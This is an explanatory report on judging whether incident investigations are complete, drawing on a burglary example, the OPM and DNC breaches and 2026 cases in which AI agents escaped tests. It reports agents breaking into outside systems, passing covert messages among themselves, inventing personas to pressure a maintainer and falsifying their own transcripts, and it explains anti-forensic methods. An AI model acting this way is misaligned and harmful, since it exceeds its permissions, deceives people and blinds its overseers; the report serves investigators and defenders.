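# Assessing whether an incident investigation has found everything an agent did

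## What a complete account of an incident would contain

An incident investigation reconstructs what an intruder, or a computer program acting outside its instructions, did to the systems it could reach. Companies and public bodies investigate this way after break-ins to their networks, and in 2026 several organizations that build or test artificial intelligence had to investigate AI models. Investigators work from traces such as log files, camera footage and altered documents. When they stop, somebody has to judge whether they have found every action. An owner who believes the list of actions is complete will change the locks and passwords on it, warn the people on it, and go back to work. If the list is incomplete, a copied key or stolen password can still be used.

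Judging whether a list of an intruder's actions is complete is hard because nobody has a full record of what happened to compare it with. The intruder may also have tried to keep actions off the list by deleting records, falsifying them or drawing attention elsewhere.

### Scope, coverage and recall

To introduce the terms, suppose a woman breaks into an accounting office on a Saturday night and does ten things that matter, but the investigators never learn the total.

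The scope of an incident is the full set of systems, accounts, data, times and actions that it involved. Here it includes several rooms, the office computers, some client files and a visit two days earlier. Scoping is the process of identifying that set. The search frame is the list of places and records that the investigators search. Here they search the alarm log, the computers' logs and Saturday night's footage from the hallway camera. From these they establish that she forced the back door, took a laptop from reception and emptied the cash box.

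Two percentages describe how well the investigators have done. Coverage is the share of the intruder's real activity that the available records contain. Six of her ten actions left a trace that the office still holds, so coverage is 60%. Recall is the share of the relevant items in those records that the search finds. The investigators found three of the six, so recall is 50%. Multiplying the two gives 30%, or three of her ten actions. One of the six traces is in footage that nobody watched, which puts it outside the search frame. An investigator who measured recall only inside the frame would get three out of five, or 60%, instead of 50%.

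A completeness claim is a statement that an investigation has found everything relevant within stated limits. No set of records could support a claim without limits, such as "She did nothing else." But someone can test a narrower claim, such as "Nobody but the staff used the office computers between Saturday evening and Sunday morning."

### Four ways to miss an action

The burglar's other seven actions escaped the investigators for four different reasons.

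One action fell outside what the investigators searched. On Thursday she had come in dressed as a courier and studied the alarm panel. The hallway camera filmed her, but the investigators watched only Saturday's footage, so they would have missed this visit however carefully they watched.

Three of her actions were never recorded. In the partners' room, which has no camera, she photographed a client's tax file, copied down a door code and pressed a key into a bar of soap. Investigators can at most notice that she could have entered the room and that nothing in it would have recorded her.

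One action did leave a record, but she destroyed it. She mailed the payroll list to herself from the receptionist's computer, then erased the message and its log entry. Altering the entry instead might have done more damage, because investigators might notice a missing entry but would be misled by a false one.

The computer logs contained the last two actions, a log-in at 11:40 p.m. and a long print job. The investigators read both entries and assumed they came from an employee working late.

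Coverage is lower when records were never made or someone destroyed them. Investigators lower recall when they set too narrow a scope or misread an entry. Later sections discuss these four problems in order.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Investigators often conclude with some version of "we found no evidence of further activity." How informative this is depends on how likely the search was to find further activity if there had been any. If the investigators looked in only one place, it is almost uninformative.

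Suppose 100 offices have been burgled and half of them conceal one further action. A search as good as the one above, with a 30% chance of catching any given action, finds it in 15 of those 50 offices. The other 85 owners are told that nothing further was found, although 35 of their offices still conceal an action. Each of these owners should therefore put the chance of a further action at about 41%, down from 50%. If the search catches 90% of actions, only 55 owners are told that nothing further was found, and five of their offices conceal an action, so the chance falls to about 9%. The wording is the same in both cases, so an owner who doesn't know how good the search was can't tell how much reassurance to take from it.

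The 30% is also an average over easy and hard cases. Any action that a search missed is likely to have been hard to find, such as one in a room without a camera or one the intruder tried to hide, and the chance of catching it may have been well below 30%.

### AI agents and the records they leave

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands on a computer, open web pages or send files. After someone gives it a task, the model writes out some reasoning, issues a command and receives the result. It can repeat these steps for hours without anyone stepping in. The incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concern the company's Claude models, came from runs that Anthropic estimates at roughly 10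 to 34 hours of active work each.

The reasoning text is the model's chain of thought. A tool call is a command or request by which the agent acts on a computer system. The transcript is the stored record of one run, with its instructions, reasoning, actions and results. A case from May 2026 in the technical report by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, includes all three. An agent in a training run could not get a protein database file it needed. Its chain of thought said that another agent might have the file and that a note might reach that agent. It then wrote a file to a shared store of software packages, with the message "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" An investigator with only the store's logs would have seen a small, odd file appear, while the transcript shows why the agent wrote it.

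The largest difference between the records left by a model and a burglar is that the model's can include its written reasoning. Anthropic cautions that models do not always write down everything that affects their choices. What they do write can also mislead. In July, the company concluded from its models' reasoning that they had attacked real systems while believing the systems were simulated. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims based on that reasoning alone.

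Investigators can also rerun an agent from a chosen moment with some of its information changed, which is impossible with a human intruder. In *Alignment investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment just before Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project. They replaced the earlier part of the run with a summary and added up to 16 edits to it, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue while a second program, cut off from the internet, simulated the results of its commands. With all 16 edits in place, the model still attacked in every run they observed.

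A replay shows what a model tends to do from a given point, which is not always what it did. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, but in most of the replays it continued. So a replay cannot establish what happened in a missing part of a transcript. Replays also require access to the model, which investigators may not have. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI said the main model in its incident was unavailable even to its own researchers.

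A developer can start thousands of copies of one model at once, and each run has its own transcript, often millions of words or word fragments long. A single course of action may be spread over several transcripts. In the OpenAI incident, one agent found working log-in credentials on the internet and posted them where other agents could read them, and other agents used them. Someone who read only one of those transcripts would miss part of what happened.

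The affected organization has no transcript, only its own logs, much as it would after a human break-in. Those logs can be overwhelming. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An organization can also fail to notice the activity. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had detected it.

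### The incidents of 2026

Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from three sets of incidents, all of which occurred during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, the tester asks an agent to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the "flag." The testers had switched off safeguards that normally block help with cyberattacks so that they could measure the model's full ability.

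In one such test at OpenAI, the agents were supposed to work offline and separately. On July 8, 2026, they began leaving messages for each other in the directory names of an internal store of software packages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at the evaluation group METR and one at Redwood Research, a safety research organization. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed its part in the attack on July 21.

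Until the independent count came out in late August, the public thought one or two agents were involved in this incident, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Even the later, larger figures cover only June 26 to July 13. The independent investigation did not cover the agents' use of message boards in training, which began in May, or their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

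OpenAI's staff also saw some of the activity early but did not grasp what it meant, as with the log-in at 11:40 p.m. On June 27 an alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen message-board activity in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the security response in early July.

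OpenAI's technical report also includes an important finding of absence. Agents had replaced a trusted software image, a package from which a server starts a program, with one of their own. OpenAI "found no evidence" that any other workload had pulled or run the substitute. How reassuring this is depends on whether a pull would have left a log entry and whether the investigators would have found it.

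Anthropic began reviewing its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. On July 30 it reported three incidents in six runs, out of 141,006 runs reviewed. In each incident, Claude had broken into an outside organization's real systems. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In August, a fourth incident was found in a set of transcripts that the July review had missed, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. This incident was from January, although the first account had dated the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The scan also detected the four known incidents, which is some evidence of its recall, though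 four is a small sample.

The third set comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of one test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees, reporting such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI checked all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, so its count of 19 covers that one test. When it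 published the report, it was still auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior it might have missed.

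## Setting the boundary of the search and deciding when to stop widening it

An investigation usually starts from one trace, such as an unfamiliar program on one computer, and investigators must then decide where else to look. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes judging an incident's size as one of the hardest parts of responding to it, and tells responders to look for signs of an intruder on other potential targets as well as on systems known to be affected. Otherwise, the intrusion can continue on systems that nobody is watching.

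When NIST published the previous edition of its incident response guide in 2012, most incidents were narrow and responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The current edition no longer explains in detail how to carry out a response, because the details change too often and differ too much between organizations. Investigators therefore rely on methods developed in practice.

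### Following one trace to the next

Responders usually widen a search in a loop. They take a known trace, sweep every system for it, and examine each system where it turns up. If they find new traces there, they sweep every system again for those.

Suppose the accounting office has eight PCs and four servers, which handle files, backups, payroll and email. An employee finds an unfamiliar program on her PC. The investigators calculate the program's fingerprint, a short code that identifies exact copies of a file, and check all twelve computers for it. They find a copy on a colleague's PC. The logs on both PCs show that someone installed the program using an account called "helpdesk."

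In the second cycle, they search all twelve computers for log-ins by the helpdesk account. They learn that it logged in to the file server at 2 a.m. and created an account there called "scan2." In the third cycle, they search for scan2 and find that nobody used it anywhere else. They have now found three affected computers and two suspicious accounts, and the earliest trace is 20 days old.

If they had searched only for copies of the program, they would have stopped at two PCs, because the intruder never installed it on the file server. Real intrusions also tend to spread across different kinds of systems, each of which needs its own kind of search. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on more than 750 cases, found that 87% of intrusions involved more than one "attack surface," such as staff computers, networks, cloud services and user accounts.

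OpenAI's responders followed a similar chain in July 2026. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory, the package store that the agents had been using as a message board. Hugging Face had announced a break-in three days earlier, but nothing yet connected the two events. OpenAI found that an earlier test run had involved a file on an outside storage service. That file led the responders to an account on the service that the agents had used to prepare attacks, and in the account's files they found log-in credentials for Hugging Face.

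On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible for the break-in.

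### What it means when a cycle finds nothing new

The usual rule is to stop when a full cycle adds nothing new, because the investigators then have no new trace to search for. But this method can lead them only to activity linked to the first trace by a chain of other traces. If the intruder in the example also read the owner's email from home with a stolen password, using none of the same programs or accounts, more cycles would not uncover it. A chain can also break because a log is missing or somebody overlooked an entry. An empty cycle therefore shows only that the investigators have exhausted this method from this starting point.

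Investigators can also run searches that don't start from a known trace. For example, they could list every account created in the past three months, or every log-in that is unusual for that user. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response company, recommends routine searches of this kind, in which analysts rank authorized activity by how common it is and examine the outliers.

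Accident investigators have a related problem, since they can always trace the causes of an accident further back. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued that they tend to stop when the information runs out or when they reach a familiar cause they know how to fix. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals in a 2009 paper, *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, and concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the manuals' assumptions about how accidents happen.

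OpenAI's response to a July 4 outage fits both descriptions. The package store crashed that day under heavy use by agents. Responders found an unauthorized user and add-ons that could run commands, which meant somebody had gained administrator control of the store. This was a familiar kind of problem, and they applied the usual remedy. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the store with the vulnerable paths blocked. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, so the repair seemed to work. The tests resumed on July 7.

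Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again by exploiting a different flaw, and that afternoon they started a new message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had believed the problem was fixed. Its responders had investigated and repaired a compromised piece of software. Those in charge had missed the significance of the earlier message board, so they had no reason to ask whether agents could build another.

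### Working down from everything within reach

The loop gives investigators a minimum scope, which is the set of systems where they found something. To get a maximum, they start from the intruder's reach, which is everything it could have touched with the access it had. They list the credentials it held, what those credentials permitted, and which systems it could connect to. Then they cross out each system that they have positive evidence the intruder did not use. The systems that remain are the maximum scope.

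In the accounting office, the helpdesk account has administrator rights on all eight PCs and on the file and backup servers. One of the affected PCs also held a saved password for the payroll server. Together, the account and the password give access to eleven of the twelve computers.

| Computers | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two PCs and the file server | Traces of the intruder | Affected |
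| Five PCs | Complete log-in records show no use of the intruder's accounts | Excluded |
| One PC | Somebody reinstalled it last week, which erased its logs | Open |
| Backup server | Its logs go back only seven days | Open |
| Payroll server | Its logs show log-ins that could be the employee's or the intruder's | Open |
| Email server | None of the intruder's credentials work there | Out of reach |

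The intruder therefore used between three and six computers. A careful owner would treat all six as affected, rebuild them, and warn everyone on the payroll. This can be expensive. NIST's guidance says an organization may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system when it doesn't know all the methods of a highly sophisticated intruder. Mandiant warns that companies that cannot prove how far an intrusion went may have to assume the worst and disclose it to their customers.

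The list depends on how well the investigators know what the intruder could do. They ruled out the email server because of its permissions, but permissions only limit an intruder if the software enforces them correctly. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential so that they could download packages from the store. On June 26, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to turn it into an administrator's credential. A list based on the agents' permissions that morning would have left out everything that only an administrator could do. If an agent can find new flaws, it is safer to exclude a system because intact logs show no activity than because the agent lacked permission to use it.

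An agent's reach also grows during an incident. In the three days after one of OpenAI's agents shared the Hugging Face credentials it had found online, agents collected more from inside Hugging Face, including credentials for its private network, cloud services and messaging platform. So investigators have to redo the list whenever they learn of another credential, and some entries may concern organizations whose systems they cannot search.

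A copied key can let an intruder back in even after responders have removed all its programs. Earlier agents had left material for forging administrator credentials in the package store. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. They could create new credentials whenever they needed them, so they did not have to leave a hidden program behind, and a search for hidden programs would have missed this way in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this model belonged to the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model.

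### How far back to look

The earliest trace at the accounting office is 20 days old, but the intruder may have arrived well before that, since many intruders stay much longer than 20 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which covers the company's investigations in 2025, reports a median dwell time (how long an intruder is present before anyone detects it) of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage cases was 122 days, and about 12% of all intrusions went undetected for more than six months.

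In 34% of cases, victims learned of the intrusion from an outsider, such as the police or a security company. In another 14%, they learned of it from the attacker, typically in a ransom note. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, was 25 days when an outsider told the victims and nine days when they detected the intruder themselves.

These times may be underestimates, because investigators can only count from the earliest activity they find. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives an intruder hidden access, lasted 393 days on average before anyone noticed, so the logs from the first ten months would usually be gone by then. If the accounting office also keeps log-in records for 90 days, those records rule out the five PCs for that period only.

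It also matters whether investigators know how the intruder got in. Mandiant reports that, in investigations that identified a way in, 32% of intrusions began with the exploitation of a software flaw. In the other investigations, responders could not be sure that they had closed the entry point. This is especially hard to determine on routers and similar network devices, which have little storage and cannot run the usual security tools, so they often hold too few traces to show what needs cleaning (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

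In 10% of the intrusions where the entry method was known, and in 30% of ransomware cases, the intruder used access that a separate group had already established. Investigators who find one intruder therefore have good reason to look for another.

### Two clean-ups that left something behind

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, failed to do this in 2014. The House Oversight Committee published the official account, a staff report titled *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), after a year-long investigation. According to SecurityWeek, the government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, told OPM in March 2014 that a third party had seen hackers taking data from OPM's network. The Register (2016) reports that the hackers had mainly taken technical descriptions of the network and files belonging to its administrators.

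OPM decided to watch the intruder, whom the committee calls Hacker X1. On May 7, while it was watching, another intruder, Hacker X2, logged in with the credentials of a contractor that carried out background investigations. X2 installed malicious software and created a hidden way back in (Krebs on Security, 2016). OPM did not notice. It was preparing to expel X1, who was getting close to the files on people's security clearances and had put programs that record keystrokes on several important machines. On May 27, in an operation called the "Big Bang," OPM shut down servers and cleaned the infected machines, and it was confident that it had removed X1's foothold.

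The intruder X2 was still there and, according to CBS News, stole background investigation files, personnel files and fingerprint data over the following months. OPM learned of it only in April 2015, when an agency contractor traced the flow of stolen data to an internet address.

The investigators had watched X1 for about two months, but what they learned did not lead them to X2, who had logged in with valid credentials. They would have had another chance to find X2 if they had started with everything an intruder could have reached and narrowed the search from there. Because X1 had stolen information about the network, they could have asked who else might use it and which accounts, including contractors' accounts, they could positively clear. They might still have missed X2, since an intruder using a contractor's real credentials can look like the contractor at work, but they would at least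 have known that they could not rule out a second intruder.

Whether X1 and X2 were connected is still disputed. Dark Reading's *OPM breach two waves of attacks likely connected congressional probe concludes* reports that OPM declared them unrelated and that the committee criticized it for doing so. Either way, OPM had missed part of one incident or all of a second one.

In 2016, Russian military intelligence officers broke into the Democratic National Committee's network and installed a program called X-Agent. Responders removed the program in June. But according to a US indictment of twelve of the officers, a version for Linux, an operating system common on servers, remained on the network until around October. It was set up to contact linuxkrnel.net, a domain the Russians had registered, whose name resembles "Linux kernel", the core of Linux.

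The DNC disputed what this implied, replying that the Linux version was a remnant of the original hack and was in quarantine, according to Dark Reading's *Mueller probe yields hacking indictments for 12 Russian military officers*. If so, the responders had found and isolated the program, and the failure was much less serious than the indictment suggests. Either way, the case shows why a sweep should not rely on one kind of trace. A Windows program's fingerprint will not match a Linux version of it, but if both versions contact the same address, searching the network's records for that address can find both.

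### Expelling the intruder or watching longer

OPM had to choose between expelling X1 quickly and watching for longer. Watching can reveal more of an intruder's programs and accounts. If responders remove only the ones they know about, the intruder learns it has been detected and can switch to the others, so OPM tried to remove everything at once. NIST advises responders to weigh this benefit against the damage an intruder can do while they watch, and warns that a deliberate delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems.

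By late May, an OPM official named Wagner thought the balance had shifted. CBS News quotes him as saying, "now the risk was becoming having them in too long." The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, later argued that OPM could have prevented the further theft if it had secured its data in March and "pulled the plug." Expelling X1 earlier would probably not have been enough, because X2 used a contractor's credentials. Securing the data could have protected it from both intruders, so Chaffetz's argument depends more on that step.

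The choice is easier for an AI developer whose own agents are misbehaving. It can stop the runs, keep the transcripts to study afterwards, and perhaps rerun the agents from a chosen point, so it gains little by letting them continue. But finding every copy of the model is difficult. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that all work involving the model family behind the attack had stopped, but on July 29 it identified another saved version of the model that was still in use and shut it down. A company under attack by someone else's agents cannot stop them at the source, so it faces much the same choice as OPM.

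### How OpenAI's account widened

OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face incident grew over five weeks. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described one incident, in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and called its findings preliminary. On July 28 it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, as well as a few accounts during other tests. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI added this to the original post and directed reporters to it.

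At Black Hat, a security conference, two OpenAI employees gave a talk on August 5 that revealed the message board, attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a similar internal incident that happened days before the attack on Hugging Face, according to SC Media (2026). The next day, the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) put the start of the agents' communication months earlier. The technical report of August 26 traced related activity back to April 20, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the package store.

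OpenAI did not publish these facts in the order it discovered them. Its responders had investigated the compromised package store on July 5, more than two weeks before the first post, and on July 20 they were already removing the agents' access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. In its July 28 update, OpenAI described the cases on other services as ones they "have been finding", which suggests that its knowledge was still growing. An outsider could not tell how much of each week's wider account came from new discoveries, and a week without an update would not have meant that the investigators had stopped finding things.

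The July 28 update also said that OpenAI had not identified any other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Yet on July 19, agents had gained full administrative control of a cluster of OpenAI's own cloud computers. They had also created connections that may have exposed part of its internal systems to the internet. OpenAI may have meant only activity against other organizations. If so, it should have made that clear, because readers could easily take the statement to cover OpenAI's own systems.

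Investigators also have to decide which events belong to the incident. In May, agents in a training run used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there that could give them access to the internet. OpenAI says this happened in unrelated research work and that it has no evidence of a connection to the July attack. But agents were already using other people's Hugging Face credentials two months before the attack. Investigators could leave this out if they asked only how the July attack happened, but they would have to include it if they asked what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face.

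The April 20 date does not rule out earlier activity elsewhere. OpenAI describes it as the date of the earliest confirmed file of this kind in 2026 in one installation of the package store. Agents also used a second installation, where the first confirmed two-way exchange of messages took place on June 17.

For AI agents, the boundary has to cover models and training runs as well as computers and accounts. OpenAI says the agents that started the July message board were trained while an earlier one was available. They may have learned the habit then, so investigators who looked only at the July tests could miss where it began. METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, whether copies of a model colluded, and how often similar incidents occurred in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR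 expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones to give the public basic facts sooner. A report from a narrower investigation should list the models, periods and systems that nobody has searched yet, so that readers don't assume it covers everything.

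## Checking whether records were deleted, falsified or never made

The investigators at the accounting office ruled out five PCs because the log-in records showed no use of the intruder's accounts. But the helpdesk account had administrator rights on all five machines, and an administrator can usually delete or change log entries. Before relying on a clean log, investigators have to check whether it would have recorded the activity and whether anyone has altered it.

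### Four kinds of anti-forensics

Anti-forensics means actions intended to destroy, hide or falsify evidence, or to avoid leaving any. Harris proposed this four-way division in *Arriving at an Anti-Forensics Consensus* (2006). Garfinkel's *Anti-Forensics* (2007) also covers attacks on investigators' software, and Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016) built a much more detailed classification from 308 anti-forensic tools. Harris's division is the most convenient here because each of the four tends to leave a different kind of secondary trace.

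Destroying a record often removes only one copy of it. The burglar who mailed herself the payroll list erased the message and its log entry from the receptionist's computer, but the office's email provider would still have a record of the delivery. The computer may also keep the contents of a deleted file until new data overwrites them, although many modern drives clear them sooner. Wiping a whole log is more conspicuous. Windows, for example, writes a new entry when somebody clears its security log. Investigators look for such entries, gaps in the records, and copies stored elsewhere.

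Hidden data stays on the computer where investigators are unlikely to look, such as inside an ordinary-looking photo. It still takes up space, and the intruder needs a program to read it. Malicious software can also make a computer omit certain files when it lists what is on its disk. To find the omitted files, investigators connect the disk to a clean computer, list the files again and compare the two lists. They can use digital fingerprints to recognize and exclude standard system files, then check whether the remaining files contain what their names suggest. If the hidden data is encrypted, investigators may find it but be unable to read it.

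Investigators check for falsification by comparing a record with others that a forger would also have had to change. Suppose the burglar had changed the 11:40 p.m. log-in to 4:40 p.m., when the receptionist was at her desk. The entry would sit between two others from late in the evening, and the printer's records would still date the print job to 11:42 p.m. Windows also stores a file's dates in more than one place, so investigators can compare them.

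An intruder can avoid leaving evidence by switching off a log or by working where there isn't one. Switching off a log usually leaves a changed setting and entries that suddenly stop. Working where there is no log may leave no trace on that computer, so investigators have to look for effects elsewhere, such as in network traffic. They can also test what the logs record by logging in, opening a client's file and printing a page, then checking which of the three actions appear. If opening a file leaves no entry, the lack of entries is no evidence that nobody opened one. The test only shows how logging works today, so investigators also need to know when anyone last changed the settings. Testing also can't recover actions that were never recorded.

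### When two logs count as one source

The best check on a record is another record that the intruder could not have changed. Investigators can easily overestimate how many such records exist.

The office's file server keeps one log of log-ins and another of the files people open. Every hour it copies both logs to the backup server. Suppose an intruder logs in as an administrator at 2 a.m., copies some client files and deletes the entries that recorded this from both logs. At 3 a.m. the file server copies the edited logs to the backup server. The investigators now have four logs on two machines, and none of them shows the intrusion. The four logs count as one source, because they all came through the file server and whoever controlled it could have altered them all. The internet provider's traffic records are a separate source. If they show four gigabytes leaving the office between 2:10 and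 2:30 a.m., the investigators have a reason to doubt all four logs.

If the server had sent a copy of each entry to another machine as soon as it wrote it, the copy would have preserved the 2 a.m. log-in. Later entries would still be doubtful, because an intruder who controls a machine can also control what it sends. Tamper-evident logging, which makes changes to existing entries detectable, has the same limitation.

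Investigators can become much too confident if they treat linked logs as independent. Suppose again that a further action is hidden in 50 of 100 offices, and that any one log has a 40% chance of showing no trace of it. If each office has two independent logs, there is a 16% chance that both miss the action, which happens in eight of the 50 offices. Both logs are then clean in 58 offices, and eight of those, or 14%, still have a hidden action. But if both logs pass through one machine and an intruder who cleans one always cleans the other, both logs are clean in 20 of the 50 offices. Then 20 of the 70 offices with clean logs, or 29%, still have a hidden action, the same share as if only one log had been checked.

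### Clocks, sequence numbers and gaps

Before comparing two records, investigators have to correct for differences between the records' clocks, using events that appear in both. Suppose 50 emails appear in both the office's log and the provider's. If the office's times are three minutes behind for 49 of them, the office's clock is evidently three minutes slow. The remaining email, which is six hours off, needs an explanation.

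The order of events can help even when the times are poor, since a computer can't answer a request before receiving it. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. OpenAI told them that it could not feasibly reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so they developed their own method of estimating them. Such estimates are good enough to put the main events in order, but a discrepancy of a few minutes would mean little.

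Many logs also number their entries. If entry 4,119 directly follows entry 4,117, an entry is missing, although the gap doesn't show what it contained. An intruder might renumber the later entries to hide the gap, but a count kept outside the log can still expose the deletion. If the email provider delivered 212 emails to the office on Saturday and the office's log lists 211, investigators should find out which one is missing.

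Gaps in time are harder to interpret. A server that logs a routine task every ten minutes should produce twelve entries in two hours, so a two-hour gap stands out. But gaps also appear when computers restart or disks fill up, and many systems delete old entries on a schedule. Investigators can check how often the server's log has gaps for ordinary reasons. If that happens on one night in 30, the chance that an unrelated gap would fall on the night of the break-in is only about 3%.

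Sophos, a security company, found in its *Active Adversary Report for Security Practitioners* (2023) that logs were missing in nearly 42% of 232 break-ins it responded to from January 2022 to June 2023. Attackers had disabled or wiped the logs in 82% of those cases, or roughly a third of the total. The figures are three years old and cover only Sophos's own cases, so the rate elsewhere may be different. Still, they suggest that when a log is missing after a confirmed break-in, investigators should suspect the intruder before an accidental cause such as a full disk.

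### How the UK institute found 19 actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its incident when network monitoring flagged the data leaving through Tor. By then the unsanctioned behavior, which AISI dates to July 25–28, had gone on for about three days. The staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had submitted to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

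The agent had used Tor to get around network restrictions on access to GitHub, the website that hosts the project, but using Tor can attract attention. AISI says its general security monitoring detected the traffic afterwards, and that nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran. If the agent had reached GitHub without Tor, its activity might have gone on longer.

The alert led the staff to one run, and reviewing all 122 revealed the other nine. AISI listed each distinct action that went beyond the scope of the test and assessed its potential to cause real-world harm. In *Not an Isolated Case*, an article for a company that sells security for AI agents, Pignati (2026) summarizes AISI's longer technical report and writes that researchers manually reviewed every run, more than 212,000 messages in total. By August, AISI had also rescanned about 40,000 older runs for similar behavior.

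The number 19 depends on what counts as a distinct action. Most of the 19 come from one agent's sustained effort to get its code accepted. The total would be lower if a fake account and the messages sent from it counted as one action, and higher if every message counted separately. The count of ten runs depends less on such choices.

One agent left instructions for reusing its GitHub accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. A single account's activity could therefore come from several runs, and investigators would need the transcripts as well as GitHub's records to tell which agent did what. AISI and GitHub have since removed material that the agents left on the site, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the list.

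After its code was challenged in public, the agent behind the worst case also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Pignati adds that it rewrote the history of its code changes and apologized for an "honest mistake." Willison (2026) describes a diagram in the technical report showing how the agent responded when a GitHub user warned that the code contained malware. The agent denied this from one account and used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code and found no malware. It planned to post the second message a few minutes after the first so that they would not look coordinated. It then used the first account to thank the second for "the independent verification."

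A reader of the public page would have seen two people vouching for the code, but one agent was writing for both, so one source looked like two, as with the file server's logs. The agent's recorded reasoning, including its plan for timing the comments, showed that they were coordinated.

A transcript can also mislead without any tampering. When a run grows too long for the agent's model to handle, a model summarizes the earlier part and the agent continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues used the same process to prepare their later replays and found that the summary referred to real people and things with words such as "persona" and "sim," which they had to correct before using it. Investigators who read only the summaries could adopt the agent's mistakes, so they need to read the original steps too.

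### Falsified commands in OpenAI's transcripts

The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their own transcripts. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they had worked out how to produce the answer without solving them. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for this. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had not set up such a check.

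At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. More than 15% of the assignments that one leading agent gave to others concerned such tampering. The agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. They shared it on their message board, where other agents quickly tried it.

At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contain tool calls falsified in this way. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small tests like this, all easy to spot. They also looked for subtler falsification, and for agents that had falsified many commands to achieve some larger goal, and found neither. But subtle falsification is designed to be harder to detect, so they could not rule out having missed some.

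To use the method, an agent first had to take preparatory actions that appear in the transcript, and the method did not let it see results that the transcript left out. Investigators can therefore search for those actions and treat later commands in the same runs as unreliable until another record confirms them.

The agents also made little effort to disguise their chain of thought. In the "SPOOFTEST" run, the agent wrote afterwards that the spoof had worked. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to manipulate a transcript, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Their openness makes their tests easier to find, but an agent trying to deceive human investigators might not write down its plans so freely.

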